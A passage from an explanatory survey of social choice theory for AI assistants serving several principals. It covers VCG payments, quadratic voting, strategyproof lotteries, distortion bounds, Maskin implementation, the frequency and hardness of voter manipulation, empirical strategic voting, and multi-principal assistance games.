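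LeGrand and colleagues tried to get around this by letting their software play the averaging game with shares that must add up to 100%. In their example, one player's ideal division is (50%, 50%, 0%) and another's is (25%, 25%, 50%). If both are honest, the result is exactly what the second player wants. If the first player reports (20%, 60%, 20%) instead, the result becomes (12.5%, 50%, 37.5%). The straight-line distance from his ideal falls from 0.61 to 0.53, so the lie helps him if he judges outcomes by that distance. In simulations with up to 13 players and three to six uses for the money, a random lie brought the result closer to the liar's ideal between 2% and 7% of the time. It never brought one share closer to his ideal without moving another further away. This suggests that lying wouldn't help someone who refuses to accept a worse result on one share for a better result on another,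 but the simulations don't prove it.

Rules that reward honesty can do much worse in other spaces than on a line. Feldman and colleagues point out that, by a result of James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra, any deterministic strategyproof rule in some spaces can produce an outcome that is worse than the best one by a factor that grows with the number of voters.

### Paying for influence

If principals can pay, an agent can ask how much each of them values every option and choose the one with the highest total, without rewarding exaggeration. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, dates their contributions to between 1961 and 1973.

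Each principal i reports a value vᵢ(x) in money for every option x. The agent picks the option x* with the highest total value and charges each principal for the loss that her presence causes the others:

pᵢ = (the most the others could have had without i) − (what the others get from x*).

Suppose one person values A at 30, two others value B at 20 and 5, and each values the other option at zero. A wins by 30 to 25. Without the first person, B would have won and the other two would have received a total value of 25. With her, they receive nothing, so she pays 25. The other two pay nothing, because A would still win if either of them were absent.

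The first person gains 30 − 25 = 5. If she had claimed that A was worth 100 to her, she would still have paid 25. If she had claimed 20, B would have won and she would have gained nothing. The person who values B at 20 could make B win by claiming 26, but he would then pay 30 − 5 = 25 for something worth 20 to him.

To see why this always works, write out what principal i has left after paying:

vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(x*) + what the others get from x*] − (the most the others could have had without i).

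Her report does not affect the last term. The bracket is the group's total value, counting her true value, and the agent maximises this total if she reports honestly. The payment makes her want the outcome that is best for the group, given what the others have reported.

In the meeting scheduler from the first section, Alice got Wednesday by understating how much she liked Tuesday. If we treat the utilities as money and use VCG, an honest Alice gets Tuesday. Without her, the meeting would be on Monday, which is worth 14 to Bob and Cory together. Tuesday is worth 11 to them, so she pays the difference of 3 and keeps 8 − 3 = 5. If she lies and gets Wednesday, which is worth only 6 to them, she pays 8 and keeps 10 − 8 = 2.

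The argument assumes that *utility is quasi-linear*, meaning that a principal's benefit is the value of the outcome minus the money she pays. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen observe that this puts everyone's valuations in dollars, so it is natural to add them up. They also mention Roberts' theorem, which shows that, under some conditions, a mechanism that keeps honesty dominant can exactly maximise only weighted sums of the principals' values, even with payments. So payments wouldn't let an agent exactly maximise the welfare of its worst-off principal, for example, while keeping honesty dominant.

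A dollar also means more to some people than to others. If the first person is rich, his 30 dollars for A may reflect a mild preference, while the second person's 20 dollars for B may be all he can spare. VCG would still pick A. Feldman and colleagues note that we often limit the use of money for ethical or legal reasons, as in democratic elections.

VCG is also open to collusion, because strategyproofness only guarantees that nobody gains by lying alone. The two people who want B could agree to report 31 each. B would then win by 62 to 30. If either were absent, B would still win by 31 to 30, so neither would pay anything. The group would end up with an outcome worth 25 instead of 30.

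The remaining problem is what to do with the money. If the agent gives the first person's 25 dollars to someone outside the group, the three principals are left with 30 − 25 = 5 between them. If it had picked B and charged nobody, they would have had 25. But if the agent shares the payment equally among the three, each gets 8.33, and the third person has a reason to exaggerate. By reporting 9 for B instead of 5, he raises the first person's payment to 29 and his own share to 9.67.

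An agent can hand back money without weakening the incentive to be honest if each person's refund depends only on what the others reported. But the economists Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no strategyproof mechanism can always both pick the option with the highest total value and pay out exactly what it takes in.

### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, is a simpler way to charge for influence. Voters buy votes for or against a proposal, and v votes cost v², so one vote costs 1 and ten cost 100.

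The square makes people buy votes in proportion to how much they care. Suppose the outcome is worth u to a voter, and she thinks each extra vote has a probability p of changing the result. She expects to gain p·u·v from v votes and pays v², so she does best with

v = p·u/2.

A voter who cares twice as much buys twice as many votes. If everyone has the same p, the side with the higher total value wins. If v votes cost only v, this wouldn't happen, because a voter would either buy none or keep buying as long as she could affect the result.

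Unlike VCG, quadratic voting isn't strategyproof. The best number of votes to buy depends on p, which depends on what everyone else does. If p is 0.2 for the same three people, the first person buys 3 votes for A, and the others buy 2 and 0.5 votes for B, so A wins by 3 to 2.5. But if the second person knows this, he can buy 2.6 votes instead of 2. This costs him an extra 2.76 and wins him an outcome worth 20. The first person would then want to buy more votes as well.

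In a large electorate, nobody can aim that precisely. Steven Lalley and Weyl proved that, when voters' values are independent draws from the same distribution, the welfare lost in equilibrium shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows. Because this result depends on a large electorate, it doesn't help an assistant that serves a family of four.

Collusion is a problem here too, because one person pays 100 for ten votes, while ten friends who buy one vote each pay 10 in total. To reduce the effect of wealth, an organiser can give everyone the same number of credits to spend across many questions. But a voter who cares about just one question has no other use for her credits, so she will spend them all on it, whether she cares a little or a lot.

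### Drawing lots

A rule can also use chance, in which case voters compare lotteries over the options. Such a rule is strategyproof if an honest ballot gives each voter the highest expected utility, however the others vote.

The best-known example is *random dictatorship*, which draws one voter by fixed probabilities and picks her favourite. Your ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then you get what you named, so naming your favourite is your best choice. If each of the seven colleagues is equally likely to be drawn, A and B each win with probability 3/7, and C wins with probability 1/7.

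Another example is to draw two options at random and hold a majority vote between them. For the colleagues, B beats both A and C, and A beats C, so B wins with probability 2/3, A with probability 1/3, and C with probability 0.

In 1977 Gibbard proved that the strategyproof lotteries over ranked ballots are exactly the mixtures of strategyproof rules of two kinds, *unilateral* and *duple*, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen state the theorem. A unilateral rule uses only the ballot of one fixed voter, though it may give her second or third choice some probability. A duple rule always chooses from the same two options.

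These mixtures are strategyproof because the agent draws one of the rules with probabilities that don't depend on the ballots and then applies it. Since honesty is best under each rule, it is best on average. It is harder to show that there are no others. An important step is to consider a voter who swaps two neighbouring options on her ballot, say B and C. Under a strategyproof lottery, this can only move probability between B and C. If it also changed the probability of A, some voter who felt strongly enough about A would gain by making the swap or by undoing it.

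Suppose we also require that an option win for certain if everyone ranks it first. With three or more options, this leaves only random dictatorship. A duple between A and B fails the test when everyone ranks C first, so the mixture can't contain any duples. A unilateral rule passes only if it always picks its voter's favourite.

Gibbard's 1978 paper extended the analysis to other kinds of ballot, as long as each voter has a finite number of actions. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that this excludes mechanisms that ask for exact utilities, because there are infinitely many possible reports. When they wrote in 2013, nobody had fully described which of those mechanisms are strategyproof. Some that are strategyproof use information a ranking doesn't show. For example, an agent could draw a voter at random and offer her a choice between her second favourite for certain and a coin toss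 between her favourite and her least favourite. Her choice would depend on how much she likes her second favourite. But Aanund Hylland had already proved in 1980 that if a unanimous favourite must always win, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery, even if the agent asks for utilities.

### How much welfare do honest lotteries lose?

Computer scientists compare these rules by their *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible social welfare to the welfare the rule achieves. A rule with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible welfare, and a rule with a distortion of 4 may achieve only a quarter of it. When people have costs instead of utilities, distortion is the worst-case ratio of the rule's cost to the lowest possible cost, so the median's factor of three on a line is a distortion of 3.

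The results depend heavily on how we compare different people's utilities. Shah (2026), in *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441*, explains that if we multiply all of one voter's utilities by a thousand, her ranking stays the same, so rankings can't put different voters on a common scale. Researchers therefore assume one, and they mostly use one of these three:

- Under *unit-sum* utilities, each voter's utilities add up to 1.
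- Under *unit-range* utilities, each voter's favourite is worth 1 and her least favourite 0.
- In the *metric* model, voters and options are points in a space, and a voter's cost for an option is her distance from it. The distances are already on a common scale.

The table gives the known bounds for lotteries with m options. "Order √m" means that the distortion grows in proportion to √m, ignoring constant factors.

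| Assumption | Best lottery that uses rankings | Best strategyproof lottery that uses rankings | Random dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit-sum | order √m | order √(m log m) | order m^1.5 |
| Unit-range | order √m | order m^(2/3) | order m |
| Metric | between 2.1126 and 2.1441 | between 7/3 and 3 | just under 3 |

*Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) collects the bounds in the first two columns for unit-sum and unit-range utilities. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives the unit-sum result for random dictatorship, and Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen give the unit-range one.

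Under unit-sum utilities, rewarding honesty sacrifices very little welfare. With m options, the best strategyproof lottery is worse than the best lottery of any kind by a factor that grows only as √(log m). Random dictatorship does much worse. If the number of options grows a hundredfold, its worst case becomes about a thousand times worse, while the best lottery's, which grows as √m, becomes about ten times worse.

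The lottery that achieves √(m log m) is called the *harmonic rule*. As *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) describes it, half the time the rule picks an option uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks an option with probability proportional to its harmonic score. An option gets 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place, and so on. This weighted draw is the same as choosing a random voter and picking her first choice twice as often as her second and three times as often as her third. A voter who moves a worse option above a better one shifts probability towards the worse one, so she can't gain by lying.

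Under unit-range utilities, strategyproof rules lose more welfare. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that a strategyproof lottery based on rankings can't do better than order m^(2/3), and their own rule achieved m^(3/4). *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019) reached the m^(2/3) bound with a rule that picks a random option half the time and otherwise draws a random voter and picks one of her top m^(1/3) options.

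Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen show that with three options and many voters, random dictatorship and a majority vote on a random pair each guarantee about half of the best attainable welfare. The best strategyproof lottery that uses only rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. One that also uses utilities can guarantee more than 66%, but they prove that no strategyproof rule of any kind can guarantee 94% for every number of options.

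In the metric model, the number of options matters much less. *Metric Distortion Bounds for Randomized Social Choice* (2021) gives random dictatorship a distortion of 3 − 2/n with n voters. This is slightly lower than the distortion of 3 for the best deterministic rule, which is not strategyproof. *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting* (2019) shows that the worst-case distortion of lotteries based only on first choices approaches 3 as the number of options grows, so a rule has to use more than first choices to do much better.

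Shah's lottery, which isn't designed to be strategyproof, lowers the distortion to 2.1441. The paper is a recent preprint, and Shah obtained the proofs with the language model GPT-5.6 Sol and checked them himself. Feldman and colleagues proved that no strategyproof lottery based on rankings can guarantee a distortion below 7/3, or about 2.33, even when the space is a flat plane. If Shah's result holds, requiring strategyproofness raises the lowest distortion a lottery can guarantee in the metric model too. Feldman and colleagues didn't find a strategyproof lottery that does better than random dictatorship's 3, so the best possible guarantee for such lotteries could be anywhere from 7/3 to 3.

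All of these figures are for the worst possible profile, so they don't show how well a rule will work for the people an agent serves.

### When a lottery ignores the compromise

Random dictatorship can also miss an option that everybody would like. Suppose ten colleagues choose among eleven restaurants. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to her, and each ranks the same Italian place second and values it at 0.9. The other restaurants are worth almost nothing to her. The Italian place would give the group a total of 9, but random dictatorship never picks it because it is nobody's favourite. The group always gets a total of about 1 instead.

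Other strategyproof lotteries give the compromise a chance. If the assistant draws two restaurants at random and holds a majority vote, the Italian place is in the draw 18% of the time, and it then wins by 9 to 1. The harmonic rule picks it 13% of the time. Either rule roughly doubles the expected total, though it remains far below 9. Both rules can also miss a restaurant that is everyone's favourite. If all ten colleagues had the same favourite, the harmonic rule would still choose a different restaurant 79% of the time. This trade-off is unavoidable because, by Gibbard's theorem, random dictatorship is the only strategyproof lottery that always chooses a unanimous favourite.

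One reply is that some decisions don't matter enough for this to be a serious problem. In *A Game Theory Toolkit for Voting Rules*, a survey in SIGecom Exchanges (2026), Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang accept that deciding an election by chance can be unsettling, but think it feels more natural for low-stakes decisions among friends. They also point out that ancient Athens filled many public offices by lot. Ebadian et al. add that we can read a lottery as a way to divide time or money. If the colleagues have lunch together every week, random dictatorship gives each of them her favourite about one week in ten. That is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection, because they would all be much happier going to the Italian place every week.

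The other reply is to use a better lottery and give up on strict strategyproofness. The survey describes *maximal lotteries*, which are chosen so that a random voter prefers any given rival option to the lottery's pick at most half the time. When there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always picks it, so the colleagues would go to the Italian place. Since the rule also respects unanimous favourites and isn't a random dictatorship, it can't be strategyproof. But none of the ten colleagues could gain by misreporting her preferences here, because the Italian place beats every other restaurant by 9 to 1 and would still beat each by at least 8 to 2 if one colleague changed her ballot.

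## What happens when voters are not honest?

A designer who thinks the drawbacks of strategyproof rules are too great can instead assume that people will vote strategically, and look for a mechanism that produces a good result when they do. Maskin's fuel game is an example of such a mechanism.

In economics, a social choice rule lists the acceptable options for each preference profile. A mechanism *implements* the rule if its equilibrium outcomes at every profile are exactly the acceptable options. Maskin and Sjostrom (2002), in *Implementation Theory*, explain why it isn't enough for one equilibrium to have an acceptable outcome. Suppose seven colleagues know one another's preferences, and their assistant asks each of them for the whole profile. If at least six reports agree, it acts on those and ignores the seventh. Honest reporting by all seven is then a Nash equilibrium, because nobody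 can change the outcome alone. For the same reason, it is also an equilibrium for all seven to report the same false profile.

### Too many equilibria

Plurality has the same problem. If all seven colleagues vote for C, which six of them like least, nobody can gain by switching, because C would still win by 6 to 1. In *When are Plurality Rule Voting Games Dominance-Solvable?*, Dhillon and Lockwood (1999) point out that with three or more voters, any option can win in a Nash equilibrium, even one that everybody ranks last, as long as each voter believes that all the others will vote for it.

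Bad outcomes remain possible even if we assume that nobody submits a *weakly dominated* ballot, meaning one that is never better for the voter than some other ballot and is sometimes worse. With more than three voters, the only such ballot under plurality is a vote for your last choice, so the assumption rules out the seven votes for C. But all six A and B voters could still vote for A. A would then win although a majority prefers B, and no B voter could change the result by switching back.

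Building on a result by Francesco De Sinopoli, Dhillon and Lockwood show that this refinement excludes at most one option. With more than three voters and ties broken at random, every option wins with a probability of at least one half in some equilibrium without dominated ballots, except possibly an option that loses to every other in a head-to-head vote.

### Ruling out ballots step by step

Voters can take this reasoning further. If I know that nobody will vote for their last choice, some of the other ballots I could cast may become pointless, and everybody else can work that out too. Robin Farquharson called this "sophisticated voting" in 1969. Moulin (1979) studied the procedures for which repeatedly eliminating pointless ballots settles the result, in *Dominance Solvable Voting Schemes*.

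For the colleagues, it settles the plurality vote in two steps. First, nobody votes for their last choice, so C can get at most one vote, from the C voter. Second, since C can't win, the C voter does better by voting for B. The A and B voters have no reason to vote for anything but their first choice, so B, the Condorcet winner, wins by 4 to 3.

Dhillon and Lockwood prove that with three options, elimination always settles the result if more than two thirds of the voters agree on which option is worst. If the share is much lower, elimination stops after the first step. The requirement gets stricter with more options. With five, more than four fifths must agree on the worst, then more than three quarters must agree on the worst of the remaining four, and so on. When elimination settles the result, everyone ends up voting for one of two options. With four or more voters, a Condorcet winner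 then exists, but it doesn't always win. It does win if we copy the whole electorate enough times.

Some other procedures are easier to solve, and Moulin's list of them includes voting by veto and voting by a series of yes-or-no choices. Take the three principals from the second section, whose rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. They vote on A against B, and then on the winner against C. If everyone votes sincerely, A beats B and then loses to C. Strategic voters look at the last vote first, where C would beat A but lose to B. The first vote is therefore a choice between C and B, so the first principal votes for B even though she prefers A. B wins 2 to 1, and she avoids C, her last choice.

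If there is a Condorcet winner, strategic voters elect it regardless of the order of the votes. In a cycle like this one, the order determines which option wins.

### Beliefs about close races

Repeated elimination assumes that voters know each other's preferences and trust each other to reason correctly. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) assumes only that voters have beliefs about which options are in contention. In a *voting equilibrium*, people vote according to their preferences and those beliefs, and the result justifies the beliefs. The paper proves that such an equilibrium always exists.

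*Approval Voting* describes the beliefs as "close-race" probabilities. Write pᵢⱼ for the probability that options i and j are so close at the top that one vote decides between them, and uᵢ for the voter's utility from i. If an extra vote for i changes the result from j to i, she gains uᵢ − uⱼ. The expected gain from a vote for i is therefore

Gᵢ = sum over every other option j of pᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ).

Under plurality she votes for the option with the highest Gᵢ. Under approval voting she approves every option with a positive one.

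Suppose C is worth 10 to a voter, B is worth 6 and A is worth 0. She thinks the probability of a close race is 0.10 for A and B, and 0.01 for each of the other two pairs. Then a vote for C is worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 4 = 0.14, while a vote for B is worth 0.10 × 6 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.56. She votes for B under plurality, and approves both B and C under approval voting. If she thought the close race would be between B and C, she would support only C under either rule.

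Different beliefs about which candidates are in contention can each come true once voters act on them. Suppose 30% of voters rank the candidates A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, A, C, and 40% rank C first. If the 60% who rank C last think the race is between A and C, they all vote for A, who wins. If they think it is between B and C, they all vote for B, who wins. But if they think A and B are equally likely to challenge C, they split their votes and C wins, although most voters like C least. Myerson and Weber also considered candidates who choose their positions, and found that plurality does little to restrict where the winner of a three-candidate race stands, whereas approval voting leads to a winner at the median.

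In practice, a majority may coordinate only partly. In New York's 1970 Senate election, the conservative James Buckley won with 39% of the vote. Two candidates to his left split the rest, with 37% for Richard Ottinger and 24% for Charles Goodell. If one in twelve of Goodell's voters had switched to Ottinger, Buckley would have lost.

*On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007) models a group that must unite behind one of two challengers to defeat a disliked status quo. Each voter has only private information about which challenger has more support. The model has a single equilibrium, in which some people vote strategically but the group doesn't fully unite. Each voter has less reason to vote strategically when the others vote more strategically.

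### Changing votes one at a time

People in a small group can sometimes see a running tally and change their votes, as in an online poll about a meeting time. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) recounts a 2010 result by Reshef Meir and colleagues, who showed that under plurality this process always ends if people change their votes one at a time, each person makes the best change available, and ties are broken in a fixed order. In the example of the seven colleagues, it ends after the C voter switches to B, because nobody can then gain by switching.

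*Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (2024) reports that iterative voting is also guaranteed to end under the veto rule, in which people vote against one option. No other rule that gives points by ballot position, including the Borda count, guarantees this. But *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) reports that in simulations the process almost always ends, even where theory doesn't guarantee it.

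Voters rarely know the exact tally. Meir, Lev and Rosenschein (2014), in *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria*, suppose that each voter considers every result within some distance of the latest poll possible. She changes her vote only if the new one is never worse across those results and sometimes better. If everyone starts with an honest vote and they change votes one at a time, n voters choosing among m options reach an equilibrium in at most n(m − 1) steps, or 14 steps for seven voters and three options. The limit holds because each change is a compromise that moves a voter to an option lower on her own list, which she can do at most m − 1 times.

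Voters who change their votes at the same time may never reach agreement. Suppose two people rank A, B, C, two rank B, A, C, and three vote for C. Ties are broken alphabetically, so C leads with three votes to two each for A and B, and any one of the first four voters could defeat it by switching to their second choice. If all four switch at once, the A supporters vote for B, the B supporters vote for A, and C still wins. All four then have the same reason to switch back, and the cycle can repeat forever. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (2020) finds cycles under approval voting too. An assistant can avoid the problem by letting people change their votes one at a time.

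### Maskin's theorem

So far we have taken familiar procedures and asked what outcomes strategic voters would reach. Maskin started from the outcome the designer wants and asked whether any mechanism has equilibria that always produce it. He circulated his answer in 1977 and published it in 1999 as *Nash Equilibrium and Welfare Optimality*.

The answer depends on *monotonicity*, a condition that Reny's proof used for rules with a single winner. If x is acceptable at one profile, it must stay acceptable when preferences change, as long as no voter lowers x relative to any other option.

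Any rule that a mechanism implements in Nash equilibrium has to be monotonic. In an equilibrium with outcome x, no player can get an outcome she prefers to x by changing only her own action. This remains true if the players' rankings change but no outcome moves above x in anyone's ranking. The same actions are then still an equilibrium, so the rule has to accept x.

The Borda count fails this test. Suppose one colleague who favors A has the true ranking A, C, B, while the other six keep their original rankings. A and B tie on 9 points and A wins the tie-break. Now suppose his true ranking changes to A, B, C. A hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking, but B now has 10 points and wins. No mechanism can have the Borda winner as its only equilibrium outcome at both profiles, because any equilibrium that elects A at the first profile is still an equilibrium at the second, where it still elects A.

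Plurality fails too, and so does Copeland's rule, which counts how many head-to-head votes each option wins. Maskin and Sjostrom add that with three or more options, no mechanism can even guarantee that all its equilibrium outcomes are options that one of these rules accepts.

Maskin also proved a partial converse. With at least three people, a monotonic rule can be implemented if it has *no veto power*, meaning it accepts any option that everyone, or everyone but one, ranks first. His proof builds a mechanism in which each person names an option, a full preference profile and a whole number from 1 to n.

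- If all of them name the same option and profile, and the rule accepts that option at that profile, it wins.
- If all but one do so, the dissenter gets the option she names only if the others' profile shows that it is no better for her than theirs. Otherwise their option wins.
- In every other case, the sum of the numbers picks one person, who gets the option they named.

If the others have told the truth, a dissenter can't gain. If they have agreed on a false profile, she may truly prefer an option that the profile places below the agreed one in her ranking, and she can get it by asking for it. If nobody has such an option, the agreed option hasn't fallen in anyone's ranking between the false profile and the true one, so monotonicity makes it acceptable. When people disagree, at least n − 1 of them could each take charge by choosing a suitable number, so the situation is stable only if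 the outcome is already the favourite of all those people. The no-veto-power condition then makes that outcome acceptable.

Such mechanisms show what is possible when everybody knows everybody's preferences. Maskin and Sjostrom say that they "are not intended to be 'realistic'", and a family would be unlikely to use one to choose a holiday.

A rule that always names one winner still gains nothing from this approach. Maskin and Sjostrom show that if people may hold any strict ranking and at least three options can win, a single-winner rule that can be implemented in Nash equilibrium is a dictatorship. Such a rule must be monotonic, which makes it strategyproof, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that it is a dictatorship. *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023) uses a closely related result, which Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977, to show that more public-spirited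 voting can make outcomes worse under any reasonable rule.

The designer can avoid this problem by accepting several options. For example, a mechanism can implement the rule that rejects an option only if there is another that everyone prefers. For the seven colleagues, though, that rule accepts A, B and C, so it doesn't help them choose.

Limiting the possible preferences works better. *An axiomatic derivation of Condorcet-consistent social decision rules* (2021) shows that rules which elect a Condorcet winner whenever there is one generally fail monotonicity, but satisfy it on profiles that have such a winner. This is because an option that beats every other by a majority still does so if it doesn't fall in anyone's ranking. So if an assistant has three or more principals and knows that there will always be a Condorcet winner among their options, some mechanism implements the rule that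 picks it. The Borda count needs a much stranger limit. Puppe and Tasnádi (2008), in *Nash implementable domains for the Borda count*, find that it is monotonic if, for instance, the only possible rankings are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

A designer can also assume that people avoid dominated actions. Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava proved in 1991 that, under this assumption and with three or more people, a designer can implement almost any rule that uses only rankings and gives no one a veto. This includes the Borda count for the seven colleagues. But their mechanism uses endless sequences of actions, each dominating the one before, so it is no more practical than Maskin's. None of these methods can implement a rule that depends on how strongly people feel, such as maximising the sum of utilities, unless people's choices reveal that strength through something like money or lotteries.

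### How often can a lie succeed?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem guarantees only one profile in which a voter can gain by lying. Later theorems address how common such profiles are. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan proved in 2008 that with three options, if a rule treats the options alike and isn't close to a dictatorship, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability. They assumed that all rankings are equally likely.

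Marcus Isaksson, Guy Kindler and Elchanan Mossel extended this to four or more options. With n voters and m options, they showed that some voter can gain by lying in at least a fraction

ε² / (10,000 · n³ · m³⁰)

of all profiles, where ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship. For seven people and four options, this guarantees less than one profile in 10²⁴, which tells the seven people nothing. The theorem matters because the bound shrinks only as a power of n and m, and not exponentially. A designer therefore can't make opportunities to lie vanishingly rare just by finding a better rule.

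Under a particular rule, how often one ballot can change the winner depends heavily on the size of the group. If n people rank the options at random, the leading totals under plurality or the Borda count usually differ by an amount of order √n. One ballot can change the winner only when those totals are almost equal, which happens in a fraction of elections of order 1/√n, so it is common in a family but rare in a city.

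Some rules resist strategic voting better than others. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) simulated elections under eight rules, with voters generated in three ways, and estimated how often voters could gain by voting insincerely, alone or in groups. The Hare rule, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, was the least vulnerable overall. The Borda count, approval voting, range voting (in which people score the options) and Coombs' rule (which repeatedly removes the option with the most last places) were the most vulnerable. Plurality was the most vulnerable to voters compromising on a stronger option, as the C voter did.

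### Is a good lie hard to find?

Lying might be too difficult even when it would benefit the voter. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick explored this idea in 1989 by asking how hard it is to find a ballot that elects a given option if you already know all the other ballots.

For many rules, including plurality, the Borda count and Copeland's rule, a voter can use a simple method to look for a ballot that makes a chosen option win. The voter ranks that option first, then fills each next place with any remaining option that can go there without beating it. If no remaining option can fill the next place, no ballot will make the chosen option win.

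We can try this on the A voter under the Borda count. The six other ballots give A 7 points, B 9 and C 2. He puts A first, which brings it to 9. If he puts B second, B has 10 and wins. If he puts C second, C has only 3. So he submits A, C, B, the same lie that elected A in the first section.

But Bartholdi and colleagues also found a version of Copeland's rule for which the problem is NP-hard. This means no known method solves every case quickly as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Two years later, Bartholdi and James Orlin proved the same for the single transferable vote, which is the Hare rule when there is one winner.

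This is weak protection, because NP-hardness concerns the hardest cases and doesn't rule out a method that quickly finds a successful lie in most real elections. The protection also requires many options. Three options have 6 rankings and five have 120, so a program can try them all. Isaksson and colleagues showed that a program that tries random profiles and random lies will find a successful lie in a number of attempts that grows only as a power of n and m, if it can test each attempt quickly. Software that searches for lies removes much of the remaining difficulty for a human voter.

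### What voters need to know

The method above assumes that a voter knows everyone else's ballot. Vincent Conitzer, Toby Walsh and Lirong Xia showed in 2011 that, under many common rules, a voter who knows nothing about the other ballots has no safe lie. Any lie that could help the voter might also hurt. For example, the A voters' lies under the Borda count hurt them when the B voters retaliate.

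A voter may still accept that risk, so we should also ask what is best on average. If she has no idea which race will be close, she can give every pair the same probability p. The gain from a vote for option i is then

Gᵢ = p(m·uᵢ − the sum of her utilities for all m options).

This is highest for her favourite, so she votes honestly under plurality. Under approval voting, she approves every option she values above her average.

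An assistant can give voters less reason to lie by keeping the tally secret until voting ends. This helps less in a family or team, where people usually know roughly what the others want. Secrecy also makes useful compromises harder, because people won't know which options to abandon.

### Strategic voting in real elections

Measuring how many people vote strategically is difficult because we see their ballots but not their preferences. A strategic voter whose favourite is one of the two leading candidates votes as an honest voter would.

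Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, distinguish strategic voting from misaligned voting. A voter is strategic if she considers when her vote could be decisive. Her vote is misaligned if it goes to someone other than her favourite. From Japanese general-election data, they estimate that 63.4% to 84.9% of voters are strategic, but that only 1.4% to 4.2% of those strategic voters cast a misaligned vote. Even at the top of both ranges, that is less than 4% of all voters.

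Watanabe and Kawai (2009) explain their method in a conference version of the paper. They assume only that no strategic voter votes for her least preferred candidate, which leaves a range of possible preferences. They then use the fact that strategic voting can have several equilibria, so districts with similar voters and candidates may settle on different pairs of leading candidates. If everybody were sincere, such districts should have similar results.

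The ranges are wide because the model assumes little, and the estimates changed as the work developed. A draft, Kawai and Watanabe (2010), put the strategic share between 75.3% and 80.3% and the misaligned share between 2.4% and 5.5%. In every version, most strategic voters voted for their favourite, so the number of false ballots is a poor measure of how many people would submit one if it helped them.

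German elections offer more direct evidence, because each voter has one vote for a party list and another for a candidate in the local district. Supporters of parties safely above the 5% threshold for seats have little reason to cast the list vote strategically, so researchers can treat it as a sign of their real preference and compare it with the district vote. These comparisons put the share of strategic voters at around 30%, and at about 45% in one contentious election year. The share fell to 9% when neither of the leading local candidates came from a party allied with the voter's favourite. People seem much more willing to abandon their favourite when they find one of the leading candidates acceptable.

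These elections involve large electorates, long experience and public polls, so the percentages won't carry over directly to a family or an office. A single vote matters more in a small group, but people who have to live or work together may be more reluctant to lie.

### Can strategic voting improve the result?

When the C voter switched to B under plurality, the group got its Condorcet winner. Plurality ignores everything below first place, but strategic voters restore some of that information when they vote for a second choice. In simulations, Meir and colleagues found that strategic voting under plurality generally led to a better winner than honest voting.

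Kavner and Xia studied how much social welfare changes when voters start by voting honestly and then take turns changing their votes to get the best result for themselves. In the worst case, the welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of voters. But if preferences are random, the equilibrium winner has higher total welfare on average than the winner under honest voting. The expected total gain doesn't grow with the number of voters, so the gain per person is small in a large electorate.

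This process can also miss the best compromise. Simina Brânzei and colleagues found that the equilibria it reaches under plurality are very good, but they judged winners by how many people truly rank them first. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* points out that in their model, an option that starts two or more votes behind the leader never gains a vote. In the encyclopedia's example with 21 voters, A starts one vote ahead of B and two ahead of C, the Condorcet winner. If A wins ties, no voter can change the result alone, so A wins although most people rank it last. If A loses ties, one of C's supporters switches to B, and B wins.

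The benefit also depends on the voting rule. Under plurality, people mostly lie by switching their vote to an option they can accept. Under the Borda count, they can lie by ranking a strong rival below an option they like even less, which is how the six A and B voters ended up electing C.

Some people also vote more strategically than others. In *Who Votes More Strategically?* (2020), Andrew Eggers and Nick Vivyan used survey data from recent British elections and found that older people voted more strategically than younger people, and richer people more than poorer people, while education made little difference. Strategic voting may therefore give some people more influence than others, even when it leads to a better winner on average.

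## When is an AI that learns from people holding a vote?

So far the principals have submitted something like a ballot. An AI system can also learn what people want by watching what they do or by asking which of two answers they prefer. If it learns from several people who disagree and then takes a single action, it has combined their preferences by some rule, even if its developers never chose one.

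### Learning from what people do

An *assistance game* is a model of one person and one robot who share a payoff. The payoff depends on the person's preferences, which the robot doesn't know at first and must learn from her behaviour. With several people, this becomes a *multi-principal assistance game*. In the earlier of their two papers on these games, Fickinger and colleagues study a version with two phases. First, each person acts in the environment while the robot records what she does. Then the robot acts alone, and the results affect everyone.

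In between, the robot makes three calculations:

1. It infers a reward function for each person, which gives a number for how good each situation is for her. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, because it looks for rewards that would make her recorded actions a good choice.
2. It combines the reward functions with a formula that its developers picked, such as the sum or the minimum.
3. It works out which behaviour earns the highest combined reward.

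A one-step version of this is an ordinary vote. Suppose the assistant watches the seven colleagues from the first section each pick A, B or C. It infers that each person values the option she picked at 1 and the others at 0, then adds up the values for each option. The totals are 3 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C, the same as in a plurality vote. Gibbard's theorem applies here too when the reward each colleague gets from her own pick matters little compared with what the assistant does later.

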